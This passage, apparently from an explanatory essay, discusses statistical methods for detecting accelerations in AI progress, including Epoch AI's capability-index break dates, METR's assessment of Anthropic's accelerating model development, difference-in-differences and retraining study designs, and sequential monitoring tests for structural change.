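| Mathematics index | Several mathematics benchmarks combined | Separate lines for reasoning models and others |
| WeirdML | Writing machine learning code in five attempts, without outside tools | One straight line |

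On the first three measures, reasoning models start with a one-time jump and then improve two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so the data do not determine the exact shape of the acceleration.

WeirdML is a poor counterexample because it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which Epoch AI acknowledges leaves little power to detect a break. WeirdML may also show no break because developers have not trained their models for its restricted conditions. The other three measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have accelerated as much.

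Splitting the data into reasoning and non-reasoning models also has weaknesses. Once reasoning models worked well, developers had less reason to improve non-reasoning models, so a slow trend among the latter after 2024 does not show how fast they would have improved otherwise. Epoch AI points out that the "reasoning" label covers several changes that happened within a few months of each other, including more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

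### Why the break dates differ

An April break fits poorly with this explanation. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, five months after the supposed break and about three weeks after the end of Epoch AI's interval for the break date. Developers may have used related techniques earlier, but the mismatch has a simpler statistical explanation.

Epoch AI's bent line allows a change in slope but not a jump. If reasoning models brought both a jump and a faster trend in September, the line can only approximate the jump by bending before September. The next table compares fits to the same 17 records.

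| Fit | Break date | Points per year before | Points per year after | Jump in points | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | None | 10.9 | 10.9 | None | 236.8 |
| Bend at the best date | 8 April 2024 | 8.3 | 15.5 | Not allowed | 138.2 |
| Bend at the first reasoning models | 12 September 2024 | 9.1 | 16.8 | Not allowed | 158.8 |
| Separate lines from the first reasoning models | 12 September 2024 | 8.3 | 13.5 | 4.7 | 133.0 |

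Two separate lines, split at September, fit slightly better than a connected line that bends in April. Both fits estimate four quantities, since the first estimates the size of a jump and the second estimates the date of the bend. The later of the two separate lines, extended backwards, meets the earlier one in October 2023, so a fit without a jump places the break well before September. When a jump is allowed, part of what looked like a faster trend turns out to be a one-time gain, and the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one falls from 1.85 to 1.63.

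Even without a jump, September can't be ruled out as the break date. Moving the bend from April to September raises the RSS by only 15%, and a 95% likelihood-ratio set for the break date would include September.

Allowing a jump also makes the evidence for a lasting acceleration depend more on the assumptions about noise. The t-statistic for the change in slope is 1.6 if the noise is assumed to be equally large before and after September, and 2.9 if it is allowed to differ, compared with a critical value of about 2.2 in both cases. The second calculation is more credible because the early scores are much noisier, but an analyst who chose September after looking at the data should use a higher critical value.

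Epoch AI's search found a third date, October 2024, in METR's time horizons, whose logarithm grew 40% faster from then on. This series starts in 2019 and measures mainly software tasks, and different models set its records. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than doubled the record time horizon in June 2024 but scored lower on the ECI than a Google model from the month before. With so few points in each series, a difference of one or two records can easily move the best break date by months.

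According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, METR originally suggested, based on six data points, that the time-horizon doubling time might have fallen from seven months to between three and five months in 2024. An update in January 2026 added longer tasks and supported a faster trend for models released from 2024 on.

A tool could be responsible for some of this. For example, the use of Nvidia's H100 to train notable models grew quickly in 2024. An analyst testing the H100's effect could therefore have cited the April break as evidence for it, and nobody could have used the capability scores to refute that claim.

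### Anthropic since October 2025

The most recent result comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They had access to interviews, data on computing power and scores for unreleased models. They wanted to find out whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

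The main statistical result uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). In Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR says the company made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

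METR's overall judgement, which has a wider range, is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The comparison period starts at about the time of Epoch AI's first break, so METR is describing a further acceleration after the one in 2024.

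Industry-wide growth can speed up merely because a fast-growing company becomes a larger part of the total, a problem that studying a single company avoids. For example, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Growth sped up mostly because Anthropic, which was growing about 10-fold per year, gained share from OpenAI, which was growing 3- to 4-fold.

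### How the break date affects the ratio

The comparison may start in October 2025 because that is a year before the end of METR's assessment, or because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 a month later. If someone chose the date because scores began to rise faster around then, the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow, since it does not account for the search for a break date.

Anthropic's earlier estimates were very sensitive to this choice. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it calculated the ratio of the slopes for several break dates. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* gives two of them:

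| Break at | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The rate before the break is nearly the same in both rows. The rate after the break more than doubles with the later date, because it then depends on only two models, released two months apart. One unusually good model can produce almost any slope over such a short period.

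The scores available that spring also fit a one-time jump. The line Anthropic fitted to the scores of its record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 rose by about 13.6 points per year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only 1.0 point above it, within the usual error. Limiting the data to record-setting models can exclude evidence that the old trend is continuing. Anthropic left Opus 4.7 out of the slope ratio because it scored lower than Mythos Preview.

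Researchers can use later models to tell a jump from an acceleration, because the models keep moving further from the old trend only if progress has accelerated. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone are still consistent with a jump at Mythos and no change in the rate of progress otherwise. He thinks the scores of the company's unreleased models rule this out.

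METR's data included three recent unreleased models, known by codenames. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July 2026, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October. The estimated speed-up ratio rose over the same months. Mowshowitz reports that the system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7, and METR attributes its own higher figure of 1.9 to the newer models.

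The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty, as METR's interval includes both values. But the unreleased models affect the shape of the trend and could bias it in two ways. First, if an analyst dates public models by their release and unreleased ones by the end of training, the latest scores appear too early. A two-month error at the end of a one-year period would make constant progress look 1.2 times as fast as it was.

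The other possible bias comes from selection. METR had three unreleased models from the last few months, but The Indian Express mentions only one older one, from 2022. If other unreleased models would have set records in the earlier period, including them could change the old rate. METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it is. It also notes that the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check.

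### What caused the acceleration?

METR could not identify a cause from the scores, so it relied on other evidence. It is confident that training compute did not start to grow faster, which removes the main alternative explanation for a break in capability. The other sources of progress must then have become more than 1.9 times as fast as before. If compute had supplied half of the earlier growth, for example, the other half would now have to grow 2.8 times as fast. That acceleration would be larger than the one in the ten-point example, but it would include gains from better data and from any extra computing power used to answer questions.

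METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but calls that figure very uncertain. If it is right, Anthropic's progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, just after the break date, and that AI's share has grown since. This would fit a gradual acceleration better than a sudden one in October 2025.

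Staff gave a much higher figure in informal polls, where employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae reports that METR considers this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because a gain for individuals is not the same as a gain for the whole company. Staff told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and does little of the work fully on its own.

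According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A reader who shared those expectations should probably believe the acceleration was somewhat smaller than the estimated 1.9 times, because a noisy estimate far above what seemed plausible is more likely to be too high than too low.

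Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the full report, which had about 100 pages, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to verify, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could help others go faster. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement, and METR's team disagreed in places about how to interpret the data.

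METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This gives some reason to think that the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusion, but it does not let anyone else rerun the test with a different break date or without the unreleased models. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace of progress within weeks.

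## Which study designs could detect smaller effects?

METR could not tell from Anthropic's scores why the company's progress had sped up, even though it had far more data than anyone is likely to get on a software library. A library that halves coding time might speed up research 1.18-fold, and detecting that speedup in a series like the ten-point example would take 29 years of annual data. Researchers need a comparison group, more accurate measurements, or an outcome that the tool affects more directly than algorithmic efficiency to detect effects of that size.

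### Comparing early and late adopters

In a difference-in-differences design, an analyst measures how much adopters of a tool changed and subtracts how much non-adopters changed over the same period:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose every laboratory starts at 0.75 doublings per year. The transformer then adds 0.5 doublings per year everywhere, and a library released at the same time adds 0.25 for its users. A break test on the users shows an acceleration of 0.75 but can't separate the two causes. Subtracting the other laboratories' acceleration of 0.5 leaves the library's 0.25. This also removes the effect of a new GPU generation if both groups benefit equally.

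This works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, which is known as the parallel trends assumption.

Laboratories rarely all adopt a tool at once. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, therefore estimate a separate effect for each adoption date g and each later period t. Without adjustments for differences between the groups, it is

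effect(g, t) = average of (Y_t − Y_{g−1}) among those who adopted at g − the same average in the comparison group

The comparison group contains units that never adopt the tool or have not adopted it yet. Averaging the effects by time since adoption shows whether the tool's benefit lasts or fades.

An older method fits one regression with a term for each unit, a term for each period and a single effect of adoption. It partly compares new adopters with earlier ones, which *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) calls "forbidden" comparisons. If a tool adds 0.25 doublings a year to an early adopter's efficiency and starts to do the same for a new adopter, the two gain equally, so comparing them makes the tool seem to have no effect. In *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026), a study of Java code repositories, these comparisons made up 10.8% of the weight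 in the older regression. The study also tested a fake adoption date, three periods before the real one, and found no significant effect.

The closest model for a study of PyTorch is probably *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), which examined Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The researchers identified 806 public repositories that had adopted Cursor, dating each adoption by when a Cursor configuration file first appeared. They compared these with 1,380 repositories that had no such file but had similar activity over the previous six months. From the data without Cursor, they estimated a usual level for each repository and a common effect for each month, then used these estimates to predict what the adopters would have done without it.

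The next table gives their estimates and, calculated from their standard errors, the smallest change that each comparison could detect with 80% power.

| Outcome | Estimated change | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of code changes) | +2.6%, not significant | 13% |
| Lines of code added | +28.6% | 35% |
| Warnings from automated code checks | +30.3% | 15% |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | 16% |

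A study with this many repositories would detect a lasting 18% rise in commits about 97% of the time. Lines added rose three- to fivefold in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months, a pattern the average does not show.

Commits do not measure algorithmic progress, though, and few laboratories publish comparable efficiency series. If each laboratory had ten annual estimates as noisy as those in the ten-point example, and half of the laboratories adopted the library midway, detecting a 1.18-fold acceleration would take about 45 laboratories that adopted it and 45 that didn't. Comparing subfields is no easier, because they adopted PyTorch at nearly the same time. PyTorch's share differed by at most 19 percentage points across the five conferences in The Gradient's counts in either year, so comparing them would capture less than a fifth of the library's effect.

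If adopters use the library to find a better architecture and publish it, other laboratories can copy it, and the comparison group speeds up too. When half of the benefit spreads this way, the estimated effect halves and the number of laboratories needed quadruples, to about 180 per group. The design is therefore better suited to outcomes that do not spread, such as the number of experiments a team runs.

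Early adopters may also differ from late ones. He et al. matched repositories because they expected adopters to be more active and faster-growing than the rest. Callaway and Sant'Anna point out that those who benefit most from a treatment may choose it first. In that case, estimates based on early adopters are correct for them but too high for everyone else. If laboratories adopt a tool because they are already speeding up, that violates parallel trends, and the estimates are biased even for early adopters.

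Analysts can check whether the groups moved together before adoption, but this does not prove that they would have continued to. The check also has little power when there are few time points. Callaway and Sant'Anna applied such a check to their own example, on minimum wages and teenage employment, and found evidence against parallel trends even after adjusting for observed differences.

Some repositories in the comparison group probably used AI assistants other than Cursor, so He and colleagues interpret their results as Cursor's advantage over existing practice. A study of PyTorch would have the same limitation.

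### Retraining old and new methods under the same conditions

Retraining old and new methods with the same data, hardware and accuracy target avoids the noise that comes from guesswork in published compute figures. The standard error of a slope change over a fixed period is proportional to s/√n, where s is the noise and n is the number of estimates, so halving the noise helps as much as quadrupling the number of estimates. In the ten-point example, halving the noise lowers the smallest detectable acceleration from 2.0-fold to about 1.5-fold.

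Detecting a 1.2-fold acceleration requires noise no higher than 0.1 doublings, which means measuring each method's compute requirement to within about 7%. Unequal tuning alone can cause much larger errors. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimizers, the rules that adjust a network's weights during training. Earlier papers had claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over the standard optimizer, AdamW. But changing only the learning rate in a common AdamW recipe made it up to twice as fast, a difference of up to one doubling.

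Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer's settings one at a time, repeating until nothing improved. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as this stronger baseline, and the advantage fell to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. The optimizers' ranking could also change during training, so comparisons should use finished runs.

Even careful comparisons can disagree. Another benchmark from the same period ranked the optimizers Mars and AdEMAMix above Muon, while Wen and colleagues found that Muon was faster than Mars. They attribute much of the difference to batch size, the amount of data processed before each weight update. An analyst who retrains old methods must also choose a batch size, which may favour methods from some years over others.

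Accurate comparisons also take a lot of computing time. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports on AlgoPerf, a competition for training algorithms on fixed hardware. In its main category, the organisers ran each algorithm with five randomly chosen settings and kept the best time. They did this five times and took the median. The winner trained about 28% faster than the baseline on average across eight tasks. Scoring 18 entries took about 49,240 hours on machines with eight V100 GPUs each.

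An entry in the main category took about 3,469 hours, so ten historical methods would need roughly four years on one machine, though many machines could share the work. Repeating each run is still worthwhile. On one image task, three algorithms, including the baseline, reached the target in only some of the five repetitions, so a study that ran each of them once could have counted it as either a success or a failure.

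AlgoPerf also had strong entries in both PyTorch and JAX, another library for building neural networks. Kasimbeg and colleagues take this as a sign that the benchmark's tasks run at similar speeds in the two libraries. So a retraining study could probably use either one without changing the comparison much.

Retraining also cannot remove real year-to-year variation in progress. Suppose the noise of 0.5 doublings consists of 0.4 from measurement and 0.3 from this variation, which combine as √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5. Perfect measurements would still leave 0.3, and the smallest detectable acceleration would be about 1.6-fold. A cheap study of small models could also miss much of the progress at the frontier, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that some savings grow with compute.

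### Measuring researchers' work directly

A library first affects how long researchers' work takes, so hours per experiment or experiments per researcher may be the most sensitive outcome. Suppose the natural logarithm of task time has a standard deviation of 1 (a factor of about 2.7 either way). If a library halves coding time, an experiment with about 33 coding tasks in each group could detect the change with 80% power. Total project time would fall by only 15%, because most of a project is not coding, and detecting that would take about 600 projects per group.

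Randomly assigning the tool gives the clearest answer. It is too late to do that for the first users of PyTorch, but old job logs might still show how many experiments each researcher ran before and after switching. Researchers' own estimates of their gains are less reliable. He et al. contrast developers' claims of up to tenfold gains from Cursor with a controlled experiment in which early-2025 AI tools did not make experienced open-source developers faster.

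Researchers can also compare research effort directly with progress. In July 2026, METR did this for the NanoGPT speedrun to calculate what it calls an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which humans and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than humans with smaller budgets and less with larger ones.

METR first estimated the labour cost of cutting training time by 1%. Two leading contributors described six records that had taken about 140 hours and cut training time by 9.8% in total, or about 14 hours per 1%. For the other records, METR had a language model estimate the effort from the code and discussions, then corrected for its tendency to underestimate. This gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 per hour, a 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500.

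AI agents then spent up to $10,000 each trying to improve the 78th record. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest. Its horizon depends heavily on the assumed human cost, falling to $120 at $1,000 per 1% and rising to $14,400 at $10,000 per 1%.

The human half of this calculation could help detect a tool's effect. METR found that the cost of a 1% improvement stayed roughly constant while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, so a sudden drop in cost after a tool's release would be noticeable. A constant error in the hourly wage would cancel out when comparing costs before and after the release. But METR's effort estimates are noisy, averaging 13 hours per record with a spread of about 8 hours. If the size of an improvement varies by about as much as its average, and independently of effort, then comparing one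 half of the 64 records since January 2025 with the other could detect only a fall in cost by a factor of about 2.3 or more.

The 16 hours also exclude much of the earlier work behind each idea. One contributor estimated that the general thinking and discussion behind 18 records took about 500 hours. A tool that speeds up that work would have little effect on METR's cost figure until new records appeared.

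The effect on progress can't be inferred from task speedups alone, even if they are measured accurately. In the growth model from Cunningham and colleagues, if research effort is raised to the power λ = 0.5, the 18% gain from halving coding time initially raises the rate of progress by only about 8%. The speedrun contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and one said ideas, not computing power, were the bottleneck. Faster experiments would help them only if they also led to more good ideas.

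### Making a null result informative

Researchers who find no break can make their result more informative without new data by publishing the smallest acceleration the test could detect, along with their assumptions about noise and correlation. For the Chow test on the ten-point example, they might write: "We found no significant break at year 4.5 (F = 4.97, critical value 5.14). The test had 80% power only if the rate rose at least 2.2-fold." Readers can then see that the result does not rule out a 1.5-fold acceleration. Ho, Denain and colleagues provide similar information by simulating accelerations and reporting how long their method takes to find them.

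An interval for the ratio of the two slopes is more informative still. It includes every ratio r for which

slope after − r × slope before

is not significantly different from zero. In the ten-point example, a kink regression at a date fixed in advance gives a ratio of 2.1, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 4.3. The data are therefore compatible with a modest acceleration as well as with a fourfold one.

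Bayesian analysis combines the data with an initial estimate of the effect. For example, an analyst might expect an acceleration of 0.13 doublings per year, based on the coding-time calculation, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The data alone give 0.79, and combining the two gives about 0.40. Statistically significant results from small samples tend to exaggerate effects, and this method reduces the exaggeration. But the result depends on the initial estimate, so the analyst should publish that too.

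If the analyst searched for the break date, the interval for the doubling time should include the uncertainty about that date. In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of AI systems' judgement about experiments, one measure doubled every 14.0 months before December 2025 and every 3.0 months afterwards. Resampling the data and choosing a new break date each time gives a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months for the later doubling time. Keeping the date fixed narrows the interval to 2.3 to 4.8 months, mainly by excluding some of the fastest rates.

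Analysts also need to fix the period that defines the old rate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) explains why in discussing the rules AI companies use to decide when progress has become dangerously fast. Anthropic's threshold, for example, is about double the rate expected without significant help from AI. If the rate of progress rises by 20% every year and the analyst always compares it with the previous year's rate, the ratio stays at 1.2 and never reaches the threshold. If the analyst compares it with the rate in a fixed starting year instead, the ratio reaches 2 in about four years.

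### Monitoring a series as it grows

Fixing the dates is not enough when new data keep arriving, as they do for the speedrun and for AI companies' capability scores. Chu, Stinchcombe and White (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, explain that ordinary break tests are designed to be used once on a completed dataset. They show that a test repeated indefinitely as data arrive will eventually report a break that does not exist. Suppose an analyst checks every month whether the average monthly gain so far differs from a known old rate, with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check. If the noise is independent from month to month, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten months and 37% after 100.

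Chu and colleagues propose two procedures that limit the false positive rate over the whole monitoring period. One tracks changes in the estimated coefficients. The other, called CUSUM, adds up forecast errors and signals a break when the total crosses a boundary that widens over time.

A simple boundary shows how this works if the old rate and the noise are known. Each month, the analyst subtracts the old average from the new gain, divides by the standard deviation of the noise, and adds the result to a running total, S. After n months, the alarm sounds if S is further from zero than

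√[(n + m) × (6.0 + ln((n + m)/m))]

Here m is a constant chosen in advance, such as 10. If the noise is independent and normal, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

Monitoring with this boundary detects changes more slowly than a single test planned in advance. If the monthly gain rises by half the standard deviation of its noise as soon as monitoring starts, the single test reaches 80% power after about 31 months, while monitoring with this boundary takes more than 50 months. Larger changes trigger the alarm sooner.

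A change that begins long after monitoring starts is harder to detect, because many months of data at the old rate have already added noise to the total. Leisch, Hornik and Kuan (2000) base their tests on a moving window of recent data. In their simulations, these tests compared favourably with the coefficient-tracking procedure from Chu and colleagues when the change came late. They are therefore a better choice for the speedrun or a company's capability scores, where monitoring may run for years before the tool of interest appears.
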